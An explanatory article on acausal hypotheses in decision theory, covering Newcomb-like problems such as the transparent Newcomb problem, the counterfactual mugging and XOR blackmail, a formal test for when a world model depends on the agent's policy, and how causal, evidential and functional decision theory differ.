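# Acausal hypotheses in decision theory: how an agent's model of the world can depend on its own policy

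## What are a policy, an environment and a Newcomb-like problem?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure about its situation. Most of the theory assumes that the agent affects the world only through its actions. An acausal hypothesis is a model of the world in which events can also depend on the agent's whole plan for how to act, including what it would do in situations that never arise. The usual reason to consider such a hypothesis is a predictor, which is a person, a machine or any other part of the world whose state depends on what the agent would do. Many writers call the predictor Omega.

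Philosophers began to argue about predictors in earnest after Robert Nozick of Harvard published "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice" in 1969. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal, told Nozick about it at a cocktail party.

### Policies and environments

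An action is something the agent can do at a given moment, and an observation is what it learns from the world at that moment. A history is a sequence of actions and observations. A deterministic policy is a rule that gives exactly one action for each history the agent could face.

Take a machine with a lamp and two levers. The lamp lights up green or red, with equal chances. The agent sees the colour, pulls the left or the right lever, and collects a payout. After green, the left lever pays $6 and the right lever $2. After red, the left lever pays nothing and the right lever $4. Drawn as a tree, the problem forks once for the colour and once more for the lever. A policy has to name a lever for each colour, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 policies:

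| Policy | On green | On red | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | left | $3 |
| 2 | left | right | $5 |
| 3 | right | left | $1 |
| 4 | right | right | $3 |

Only one colour lights up at a time, but a policy has an entry for both. With k actions at each of n decision points, there are kⁿ policies. For example, if the lamp lights up a second time and the agent pulls a lever again, the agent faces two possible histories at its first choice and eight at its second, which makes ten entries and 1,024 policies. Many of these policies differ only in what the agent would do after a history that its own first choice has ruled out, and on an ordinary machine such differences have no effect on what happens.

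The machine is an environment: a rule that gives the probability of the next observation from the history so far and the latest action, and from nothing else. (The payout counts as an observation.) Write μ for the environment and π for the policy. The probability of a history h = o₁a₁o₂… is then

P(h | π) = μ(o₁) × μ(o₂ | o₁a₁) × …

if every action in h is the one that π gives, and zero otherwise. The ex ante value of a policy is its expected payoff, judged before any observation:

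V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) · u(h),

where u(h) is the payoff of the history. For the lamp machine this comes to half the payout for π's lever on green plus half the payout for π's lever on red. Each term contains one entry of the policy, so the agent can settle the two colours separately. It can fix its whole policy in advance, or wait for the lamp and then pull the better lever. Either way it ends up with policy 2.

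Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) call this picture dualistic in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, meaning that the agent influences the environment only through its actions and the environment contains no other information about the agent. They consider this accurate for a chess program but often false for an agent that is part of the world, because other things in the world can carry information about how it decides.

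### Four problems with a predictor

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces an open box holding $1,000 and a closed box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the closed box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this. Nozick said only that the agent has enormous confidence in the predictor, while *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets the predictor's accuracy at 99%. To keep the agent from avoiding prediction by randomizing, Nozick added that the predictor leaves the closed box empty if it foresees a coin toss or other random choice.

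The transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, keeps the same sums, but the agent can see into the large box before it chooses. The predictor fills that box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. There are two observations, full and empty, and two actions, so the agent again has four policies. The predictor's rule depends only on the policy's entry for a full box, which an agent that sees an empty box never gets to act on.

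In the counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100, and the agent may pay or refuse. On tails, it asks for nothing and gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid on heads.

The XOR blackmail problem comes from Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. The agent's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether there are termites sends the agent a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent will not pay. (XOR means "one or the other but not both".) Paying does nothing about the termites.

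The predictor's accuracy and the payoffs are separate settings. An accuracy of 99% is convenient in the two problems with boxes, but the arithmetic in the mugging and the blackmail is simpler if the predictor never errs.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Two theories dominate the literature on such cases. Both tell the agent to maximise expected payoff, and they differ over which probabilities go into the expectation. Let s range over the states of the world that the agent cannot observe, such as "the closed box is full", and let u(s, a) be the payoff of act a in state s. Under evidential decision theory (EDT) the agent treats its own act as evidence about the state, and picks the act with the highest

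V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(s, a).

Armendt traces a formula of this kind to Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965. Under causal decision theory (CDT) the agent weighs the states by probabilities that its act cannot affect:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s) · u(s, a).

If the agent has already observed o, it conditions on o in both cases, so the weights become P(s | o, a) and P(s | o).

Everitt and colleagues derive the two formulas from a single model, in which a hidden state influences both the act and the outcome e:

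P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a).

An agent that conditions on a keeps the middle factor, and so gives extra weight to states in which that act was likely. Causal decision theorists hold that the agent should treat its act as an intervention from outside, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(a). The intervention deletes the middle factor, because nothing upstream explains the act any longer, and leaves the probability of s unchanged. The two theories agree when every state makes the act equally likely. They can disagree when P(s | a) differs from P(s) for some state that the act does not cause. Everitt and colleagues give this difference as the main structural requirement for a Newcomb-like problem.

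In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, an agent that follows EDT calculates:

- closed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

It takes the closed box only. An agent that follows CDT assigns some probability p to the closed box being full, and uses the same p for both acts:

- closed box only: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

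Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever the value of p, so the agent takes both boxes. The predictor has very probably foreseen this, in which case the agent gets only $1,000.

EDT recommends one-boxing even if the predictor is far less than 99% accurate. With accuracy q, the expected value of one-boxing is q × $1,000,000 and that of two-boxing is $1,001,000 − q × $1,000,000, so one-boxing is better once q exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. Everitt and colleagues therefore think that problems with a similar structure are fairly common, such as when employers guess whether an employee is trustworthy or spouses guess whether a partner is faithful. These guesses are well short of perfect but often well above chance.

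The argument for two-boxing does not need probabilities at all. One act dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in some, and two-boxing dominates here:

| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that whether one act dominates the other depends on how one divides up the states. Suppose the columns are labelled "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong" instead. One-boxing then yields $1,000,000 if the predictor was right and $0 if it was wrong, two-boxing yields $1,000 if it was right and $1,001,000 if it was wrong, and neither act dominates. Textbooks such as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* require the states in such a table to be independent of the acts, but that independence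 can be probabilistic or causal. "Right" and "wrong" are probabilistically independent of the act, while "full" and "empty" are only causally independent of it.

Nozick used an example to argue that causal independence is the kind that matters. A man knows that his father was either S, who died of a hereditary disease, or T, who did not. The gene for the disease also disposes people to scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he reasons that an academic career would be evidence that S was his father, so he chooses baseball to improve his chances of survival. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the man's choice of career cannot change who his father was. If a merely probabilistic link gives the man no reason to give up the dominant act, defenders of one-boxing need to explain why it gives a reason to do so in Newcomb's problem.

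He repeated the argument in 1974, when he commented on readers' letters in Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* in Scientific American. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 favoured two-boxing; the others proposed to cheat or rejected the set-up. Professional philosophers leaned the other way in the 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, with 31.4% favouring two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing.

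Yudkowsky and Soares reply to arguments of Nozick's kind by distinguishing predictors from genes. They use an example close to his, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Suppose someone offers a causal decision theorist two binding contracts: one to take only the closed box, effective before the predictor makes its prediction, and one never to smoke, effective before the cancer spreads. She would gladly sign the first, because it makes her more likely to get the million, and turn down the second, because it does nothing for her health. The cases therefore differ in a way that matters to choice, because the predictor models the agent's reasoning and the lesion does not. This is a good answer to the demand for a difference, but it does not show that an agent who signed nothing should leave the $1,000 behind, and a two-boxer can accept all of it.

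In the other three problems, the agent observes something before it chooses. In the transparent problem, an agent that sees a full box knows what is in it. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000, so the agent takes both under either theory. Such agents rarely see a full box, because the predictor usually foresees that they will take both. If the predictor is infallible, nobody ever takes both boxes after seeing the large one full, so that action has probability zero. This is a technical problem for EDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the standard definition of P(S | A) as P(S & A) / P(A), which is undefined when P(A) is zero. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every action a positive probability, and a predictor that errs 1% of the time has the same effect here.

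In the counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen the coin land heads can only lose by paying, because tails is no longer possible. The agent therefore refuses to pay under both theories.

EDT and CDT also disagree about the XOR blackmail. Given that the letter has come, paying proves that there are no termites, and refusing proves that there are. An EDT agent therefore compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. A CDT agent holds the probability of termites fixed, concludes that paying costs $1,000 and changes nothing else, and refuses.

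| Problem | Act under CDT | Act under EDT | Best policy, chosen beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | take both | closed box only | closed box only |
| Transparent Newcomb, box full | take both | take both | large box only |
| Counterfactual mugging, heads | refuse | refuse | pay |
| XOR blackmail, letter received | refuse | pay | refuse |

### The best policy and the best act

The last column compares ex ante values, on the assumption that the predictor responds to whichever policy the agent has. In the counterfactual mugging the policy of paying is worth

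½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. The $10,000 lies on the tails branch, but the policy's entry for heads decides whether the agent receives it. On the lamp machine each branch depended on its own entry alone, which is why waiting for the lamp cost nothing. Here an agent that waits for the coin and then does what is best on its branch gives up $4,950 on average.

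The sums are larger in the transparent problem. Suppose the agent takes both boxes whenever it sees that the large one is empty. A policy of taking only the large box when it is full is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, while a policy of taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. In the XOR blackmail, only EDT's choice differs from the best policy. An agent that would refuse to pay gets the letter only when it has termites, and its expected loss is $10,000. An agent that would pay gets the letter in the 99% of cases without termites, and loses $990 more on average for no benefit.

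Yudkowsky and Soares observe that followers of both CDT and EDT, if warned of a transparent Newcomb problem, would bind themselves in advance to take one box. A follower of EDT would also pay for a blindfold to avoid learning whether the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to behave as though one had. An agent is called updateless if it chooses the policy with the best ex ante value and keeps to it whatever it then observes. Some causal decision theorists, among whom Yudkowsky and Soares name Simon Burgess and James Joyce, agree that an agent should bind itself while it still can, but hold that an agent who missed the chance should take both boxes. Schmidtz and Wright also think the observation matters. They would take one box if they could not rule out that their choice influences the prediction, but both boxes if the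 closed box turned transparent, because the average winnings of one-boxers would then no longer be relevant to the decision.

An agent can foresee its own actions and still follow a policy that does badly. Everitt and colleagues call an agent time inconsistent if it plans an action for a certain history but does something else when that history occurs. They avoid this by computing the plan recursively, so that the policy specifies the action that will look best after each history. They define two versions of EDT for sequences of choices. In one, the agent takes only its next action as evidence, and in the other it takes its entire future policy, but in both it also conditions on everything that has happened so far. In the counterfactual mugging, such an agent knows before the toss that it will refuse to pay on heads, so it expects to win nothing even though its plan is consistent.

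## What makes a hypothesis about the world acausal?

In the counterfactual mugging, the agent's winnings on tails depend on what it would have done on heads. No environment can represent this, because once the coin lands tails, an agent that would have paid has the same history as one that would have refused. An accurate model has to take the agent's whole policy as input.

### Functions of actions and functions of policies

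An environment can be complicated without depending on the policy. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter (2002) allows the environment to depend on the complete history, not just the last few steps. Such an environment could contain a lender who refuses credit to anyone who has ever defaulted, but not one who refuses exactly the people who *would* default, if some of them have the same record as people who would repay.

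A policy-dependent environment can represent the second lender. It is a rule μ(o | h, a; π), in which the probability of the next observation o may depend on the policy π as well as on the history h and the action a. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents such environments as a challenge to reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards, because the standard theory assumes that the environment does not depend on the policy. It credits Bell and colleagues with formalising them in 2021 as "Newcomb-like decision processes", where the rewards may depend directly on the policy.

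One can also skip the step-by-step rule and go straight from policies to histories. Let H be a function that assigns a probability distribution over histories to every deterministic policy, and write H(h | π) for the probability that the history begins with h if the policy is π. The only requirement is that a history in which the agent acts against π has probability zero under π. A function of this kind is the simplest form of an acausal hypothesis. It contains the same information as a policy-dependent environment, apart from what follows histories that have probability zero. Multiplying the step-by-step probabilities gives H, and division recovers them:

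μ(o | h, a; π) = H(hao | π) / H(h | π).

Every environment yields an acausal hypothesis through the product formula for P(h | π) that described the lamp machine. The reverse is false, as one can see by counting. If the payouts of the lamp machine are fixed, a single number describes the rest of it, namely the chance of green. An acausal hypothesis about the same machine may have a different chance of green for each of the four policies, so it takes four numbers. The transparent Newcomb problem has the same tree as the lamp machine, with "full" and "empty" in place of the two colours, and an infallible predictor makes use of this extra freedom:

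| If full | If empty | Chance of "full" with a predictor | Chance of "full" if a fair coin decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| large box only | large box only | 1 | ½ |
| large box only | both | 1 | ½ |
| both | large box only | 0 | ½ |
| both | both | 0 | ½ |

### A test for dependence on the policy

A history is compatible with a policy if every action in it is the one that the policy gives. Two different policies can be compatible with the same history, in which case they differ only in what the agent would do after some other history, or later on. If such a difference changes the probability of the history they share, the policy is having an effect that does not go through the actions taken. This gives a test:

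**H comes from an environment exactly when, for every finite history h and every two policies π and π′ compatible with h, H(h | π) = H(h | π′).**

The histories in the test end with an observation, and they include unfinished ones.

Suppose first that H comes from an environment μ. For any policy π compatible with h, the probability of h is the product of μ's terms along h, which does not contain π. Therefore h has the same probability under any two compatible policies.

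Now suppose that H passes the test. Take any history h, action a and observation o, and choose any policy π that is compatible with h and gives a after it. Define

μ(o | h, a) = H(hao | π) / H(h | π)

if H(h | π) is positive, and choose any probabilities that add up to 1 if it is zero. The choice of π makes no difference, because all the policies one could have chosen are compatible with both h and hao, and so agree on the numerator and the denominator. The values of μ add up to 1 over the possible observations, since under π the history h always continues with a. Setting μ(o₁) = H(o₁ | π) for the first observation, and multiplying the fractions along a history, one finds that everything cancels except H(h | π). So μ is an environment and H comes from it.

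### The four problems under the test

Three of the four problems fail. For each of these three, the table gives one history that is compatible with two policies but has different probabilities under them. The predictor is infallible throughout.

| Problem | Shared history | Policies compared | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | tails, $10,000 | pay on heads; refuse on heads | 0.5 and 0 |
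| XOR blackmail | no letter, termites | pay on letter; refuse on letter | 0.01 and 0 |
| Transparent Newcomb | empty, take both, $1,000 | one box if full, both if empty; always both | 0 and 1 |

In the XOR blackmail, the chance of termites is 1% whatever the policy, but the policy affects how termites and the letter are correlated. A house with termites gets no letter if its owner would pay, and always gets one if its owner would refuse. The failure in the transparent problem also occurs with a fallible predictor. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, the two probabilities are 0.01 and 0.99.

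Newcomb's problem passes the test. The agent observes nothing before it chooses, so there are only two deterministic policies, and any history that contains an action is compatible with only one of them, which leaves no second policy to compare it with. The construction in the proof turns the problem into a machine that pays $1,000,000 if the agent takes only the closed box and $1,000 if it takes both. An agent that could see only its own choices and winnings could not tell this machine from a room with boxes and a predictor.

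For any single policy, some environment gives the right probabilities. The error arises only when an agent uses one environment to compare policies. In the mugging, an agent that models the mugger as an environment has to give the $10,000 a fixed probability q on tails. It then values paying at 5,000q − 50 dollars and refusing at 5,000q dollars, so refusing looks $50 better whatever q is. The accurate value of q is 1 if the agent pays and 0 if it refuses. To find that paying is worth $4,950 and refusing nothing, the agent needs a q that changes with the policy.

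Uncertainty about the environment does not make a hypothesis acausal. If an agent assigns weights to many environments, the probability of a history is the weighted average of its probabilities in each one. Under any two policies compatible with the history, these probabilities are the same, so their average is too. The mixture therefore passes the test and is equivalent to a single environment.

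### Newcomb's problem with a randomising agent

Newcomb's problem passes only because the policies are deterministic. Suppose that the agent may take the closed box with any probability p, and that the predictor knows p but cannot foresee which choice the agent will make. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) has a general notation for this, in which a part of the world is called a dependant if its own policy is a function F of the agent's policy. Here the predictor is a dependant that fills the closed box with probability F(p).

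The test needs a small change because a history's probability now includes the agent's own probabilities for its actions. The remaining factor, the chance of each observation given the action, has to stay the same across policies. In this case that factor is F(p), the chance of finding the million after taking the closed box.

A predictor who predicts deterministic agents correctly has F(1) = 1 and F(0) = 0, and so cannot meet this condition. If the problem came from an environment, the chance of the million after taking only the closed box would be the same for every p above 0, so it would equal F(1) = 1. The chance after taking both boxes would be the same for every p below 1, so it would equal F(0) = 0. Both requirements apply at p = ½, so F(½) would have to be both 1 and 0, which is impossible.

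Predictors that look identical to deterministic agents can therefore treat a randomising agent very differently. The average payout is F(p) × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which gives:

| Predictor's rule | Chance of a full box at p = ½ | Average payout at p = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| simulate the agent once, with a fresh coin: F(p) = p | ½ | $500,500 |
| fill the box only if p = 1 | 0 | $500 |
| fill the box if p is at least ½ | 1 | $1,000,500 |

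The middle rule is Nozick's. Under the rule F(p) = p, the simulation has the same average payout as the machine for every p, but the histories differ. With the simulation at p = ½, the agent leaves with nothing a quarter of the time and with $1,001,000 another quarter of the time, whereas with the machine it never leaves with either amount. Under the last rule, an agent that tosses a fair coin averages more than the $1,000,000 that the best deterministic policy brings. This could not happen in an environment with a single choice, because the value of a randomised choice would be a weighted average of the values of the two acts.

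There are two ways to make the problem pass again. One is to assume that the predictor also foresees how the coin lands, so that the closed box contains the million exactly when the agent ends up taking only that box. The other is to count the choice of p as the action and the toss as part of the environment. Then no two policies share a history that contains an action, just as in the original problem. So whether a problem passes depends partly on what counts as an action.

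### What "causal" and "acausal" mean here

Whether a hypothesis is acausal also depends on what counts as an observation. Suppose a friend of the agent sits behind the closed box in Newcomb's problem and sees its contents from the start, but cannot speak. If the histories record what the friend sees, "full" is a history compatible with both policies, with probability 1 if the agent one-boxes and 0 if it two-boxes. The problem now fails the test for being causal, although nothing about the boxes or the predictor has changed. "Causal" here describes the form of a model of the agent's own observations, and a model can have that form even though taking the closed box does not physically put money into it.

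A problem can fail without unusual physics. For example, a mugger who reads the agent's written instructions before tossing the coin would produce exactly the probabilities in the table.

The technical term comes from Alex Appel and Vanessa Kosoy, who introduced it in 2020 in a series of articles on infra-Bayesianism, a theory that judges each policy by its worst case over a set of generalised probability distributions. The opening article, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, explains that their hypotheses had been sets of environments. An environment responds to the agent's actions but not to its policy, which made it hard to express problems in which the policy matters. They therefore defined a hypothesis more broadly, as a function that assigns a set of generalised probability distributions to each policy. A hypothesis is causal if the whole function comes from a set of environments.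 It is pseudocausal, a weaker condition, if a policy has its effect only by making some histories contradictory. "Acausal" adds no condition to those that every hypothesis must meet, so causal hypotheses are acausal too, and it is more informative to say that a hypothesis is not causal.

The conditions on every hypothesis exclude some predictors. Appel and Kosoy require that changes to the policy in the very distant future have little effect on what happens now. If the agent faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, they allow a predictor that fills the box if the agent will one-box for the next 100 rounds, but not one that fills it only if the agent will one-box forever. They need this restriction to prove that a best policy exists. Without it, a predictor could pay 1 − 1/n dollars in the first round to an agent that will first take both boxes in round n, and nothing to an agent that never will.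 If only that payment counts, no policy is best, because an agent that will take both boxes at some point could always get more by waiting one more round.

Outside this theory, people use "acausal" more loosely. They speak of "acausal influence" when an agent's decision seems to make a difference to something the agent cannot causally affect, such as the decision of a distant copy of itself, and of "acausal trade" between agents that cannot communicate. These are claims about how things in the world are related, whereas an acausal hypothesis in the technical sense only lists which histories go with which policies. Newcomb's problem, for example, is a standard case of acausal influence in the loose sense, but a deterministic agent can model it with a causal hypothesis.

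### Lewis's dependency hypotheses

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses hypotheses about how outcomes depend on choices, where the dependence is causal in the ordinary sense. The philosopher David Lewis called these dependency hypotheses. Each one specifies how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present actions (Elga 2021, *Confession of a causal decision theorist*). The agent is unsure which of them is true, and they serve as the states in the CDT formula. Because a dependency hypothesis already captures all the relevant causal relationships, the act cannot causally affect which one is true (Huttegger 2023, *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*). The agent is therefore entitled to give the hypotheses the same weights for every act.

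Newcomb's problem has two dependency hypotheses. The table sets them beside the machine that came out of the compatibility test:

| | Closed box only | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The closed box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The closed box is empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| The machine | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

All three rows have the same form, since each is an environment, a function from acts to payouts. But a follower of Lewis gives the machine no weight, because it would be true only if taking both boxes caused the million to be missing. EDT ranks the acts in the order of their payouts under the machine. When the predictor is 99% accurate, EDT values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000, which are also the average payouts of a machine that pays out with the same chances. Both sides can accept that the machine predicts the agent's winnings correctly. They disagree about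 whether an agent should use it to choose, and the compatibility test cannot settle that.

Dependency hypotheses are also narrower, since they concern only the present act and not the whole policy. When the coin in the counterfactual mugging has landed heads, the only relevant dependency hypothesis links paying to a loss of $100 and refusing to no loss, and it leaves out the $10,000. The $10,000 would appear if the agent could sign a binding promise to pay before the mugger made a prediction, because signing would then be a present act that affects the prediction. An acausal hypothesis treats an agent that would pay without signing the same as one that has signed.

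Elga shows that the demand for causal independence can be impossible to meet. In the example, an agent is more than 50% confident in D, the proposition that certain deterministic laws of nature hold. Let H be the proposition that those laws, together with the state of the world at the start of 1900, imply that the agent will now raise its hand. The agent is sure that it can influence neither the laws nor the state of the world in 1900, so it ought to keep the probabilities of D and H fixed whichever act it supposes. If it raises its hand, D implies H, so P(D) is at most P(H). If it does not, D implies that H is false, so P(D) is at most 1 − P(H). P(H) and 1 − P(H) cannot both exceed ½, so P(D) is at most ½, which contradicts the agent's confidence in D. No set of dependency hypotheses can therefore treat both D and H as outside the agent's influence.

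Elga lists several ways to avoid the contradiction, including denying that such cases are genuine decisions and giving up theories that value an option by supposing that the agent takes it. An acausal hypothesis does not lead to the contradiction, because it does not claim that anything is independent of the agent's choice. The puzzle remains, though, because if a payoff depends on the laws or on the state of the world in 1900, whoever writes down the hypothesis still has to decide whether raising the hand goes with a different past or with different laws.

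## How can the world depend on a policy, and is the link more than ordinary causation?

An acausal hypothesis specifies which histories go with which policies, but not why. The reason matters when an agent asks what would have happened if it had chosen differently. One predictor might decide whether to fill a box by running the agent's program, and another by looking at the agent's passport. Both may have excellent records, but only the first predictor's prediction would have reflected a change in the agent's reasoning.

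### Ways to predict an agent

If the agent is a program, the most direct way to predict it is to run it on the observations it may face. The predictor and the agent then share an entire computation. If the program is deterministic and the inputs match, any change in the reasoning that would alter the agent's choice would also alter the trial run. This explains how a policy's entry for a history that never occurs can affect the world. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the predictor runs the program with a full box as input. If the program takes both boxes, the predictor leaves the real box empty, and the agent misses out on the million because of its policy for a situation it never encounters. The link weakens if the program uses random numbers or the predictor gets the inputs wrong.

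If the world contains a copy of the agent, nobody needs to predict anything. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must either cooperate or defect. Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent these payoffs:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of a full box, and David Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) defects, because defecting yields $1,000 more whatever the twin does. The twin reasons in the same way, so each gets $1,000. No signal passes between the rooms, but the twins reason in the same way from the same facts, so if that reasoning had favoured cooperation, both would have cooperated.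 The link holds even if their shoes differ in colour, as long as the difference plays no part in the reasoning.

A predictor can also study the agent's source code and prove a theorem about it, for example that the program takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. Such a predictor never runs the program, and the proof may be much shorter than the run. The two have only a logical fact about the policy in common. A sound proof establishes only what is true, so if the program's output were different, there would be no such proof. (An agent can also choose by searching for proofs about itself, which brings difficulties of its own.)

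Many everyday predictors rely on a record. An insurer reads a company's published rules, and a colleague remembers what somebody did last time. The record and the later act both come from the agent's policy, but departing from the record at the last moment doesn't change it. A different decision would therefore go with a different prediction only if the agent would also have written different rules or formed a different habit. In a related case, Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert, and death would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy offers her a lift if she will pay $1,000 on reaching the city. The driver can read only the agent's own forecast of what she will do. A follower of CDT or of evidential decision theory (EDT) knows that she would see no reason to pay once she was safe, so she cannot sincerely promise to pay, and the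 driver leaves her behind.

Finally, a predictor may rely on a statistical cue. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* quotes a version of Newcomb's problem in which a psychologist offers people a $1,000 bill. He paid $1,000,000 into a person's bank account the previous Friday if he expected her to refuse the bill. He has tried this on 200 people, half of whom took the bill, and he was wrong about one. His success rate does not show which method he used. He may have looked for a gene that determines the choice, studied the person's childhood, or used Rorschach tests. A gene influences the agent's reasoning but does not contain it. If someone with the gene for taking the bill somehow reasoned her way to refusing it, she would still have the gene, and the psychologist would still not have paid her the $1,000,000.

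### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion problem, which Brian Skyrms published in 1980, has a cue but no predictor. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, which only 1% of other people get. Smoking itself does no harm. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

Renaming the parts of Newcomb's problem turns it into this one. Smoking replaces taking both boxes, refraining replaces taking one, and cancer replaces an empty box. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, EDT again values smoking at $11,000 and refraining at $990,000, so the agent refrains. A CDT agent smokes for the same reason she takes both boxes. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent cannot consistently take one box and smoke. The probabilities and payoffs are identical, so anyone who wants to do both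 needs further information about the two cases.

The smoking lesion problem works only for agents who are unsure what they like, a requirement the philosopher Ellery Eells considered contrived. The lesion affects an agent's choice through her tastes, so if she already knows her tastes, her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Eells, and add that the problem is unfair to EDT because nobody in a population of EDT agents would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion.

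In a cleaner case, an agent can take either $1 or $100. With a tiny probability, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a medical check-up that costs $1,000. Suppose she is almost certain that she will take the $1. Taking the $100 would then be strong evidence of a cosmic ray, with an expected result of about −$900, so under EDT she takes the $1, as she expected. Taking the $100 really is correlated with cosmic rays, but the correlation persists only because she acts on it. If she were in the habit of taking the $100, cosmic rays would be correlated with taking the $1 instead.

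### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) puts the difference between a predictor and a lesion into the agent's model of the world. When two physical systems compute the same function, they say that the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both display 7336 for 6288 + 1048, whoever built them. A scribe who copies the display of a calculator in Paris also depends on the sum, because she would write something else if the display were different. Causal dependence is therefore a special case of subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours do not depend on each other. Had the scribe bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Levinstein and Soares (2020) rely on the same notion in *Cheating Death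 in Damascus*, where they argue that an agent should treat all implementations of a function as giving the same result, even when she supposes a result different from the actual one.

The two theories then differ in where the agent intervenes. Let P be her probabilities, G her graph of what depends on what, x her observation and V the payoff. She chooses the act a with the highest value of

CDT: E(V | do(act = a), observation = x)

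FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

The node FDT(P, G, x) in the graph represents the output of her decision procedure, given her model and her observation. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from this node to her act and to the prediction, and from the prediction to the closed box. Setting the node to "one box" rather than "both" therefore raises the probability that the closed box is full from 0.01 to 0.99, so the two acts get the same values as under EDT.

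In the smoking lesion problem, the node has an arrow to the act but none to the cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares let the lesion determine the agent's tastes, and therefore which of two versions of the procedure controls her act. Suppose that the version that enjoys smoking is deciding, without knowing that it is the one in control. Let p be the probability of having the lesion, and q the probability that the other version would smoke. The values are

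- smoke: p × $11,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)
- refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Smoking is better by p × $1,000, because the chance of cancer is the same in both lines. An FDT agent therefore takes one box and smokes.

CDT and FDT also use observations differently. A CDT agent who sees a full box assigns probability 1 to the box being full. An FDT agent uses the observation only to select a node. The transparent Newcomb problem has one node for "full" and another for "empty", and the prediction depends on the "full" node. If an agent who sees a full box supposes that this node outputs "both", she must also suppose that she would probably have seen an empty box. Each setting of the "full" node therefore has the same value as the corresponding policy has ex ante.

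All of this requires the agent to already have the graph. Judea Pearl developed methods for inferring causal arrows from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has such a method for subjunctive dependence, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

### When do two things compute the same function?

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that there is always a fact for the graph to represent. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. The same physical machine computes the negative of the sum if the foreigners read the minus sign as everyone else does, but the ordinary sum if they use it to mark positive numbers. MacAskill concludes that the algorithm a process runs depends on how people interpret its inputs and outputs. Whether a predictor has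 run the agent's algorithm would then also be a matter of interpretation, and FDT would often give no definite advice.

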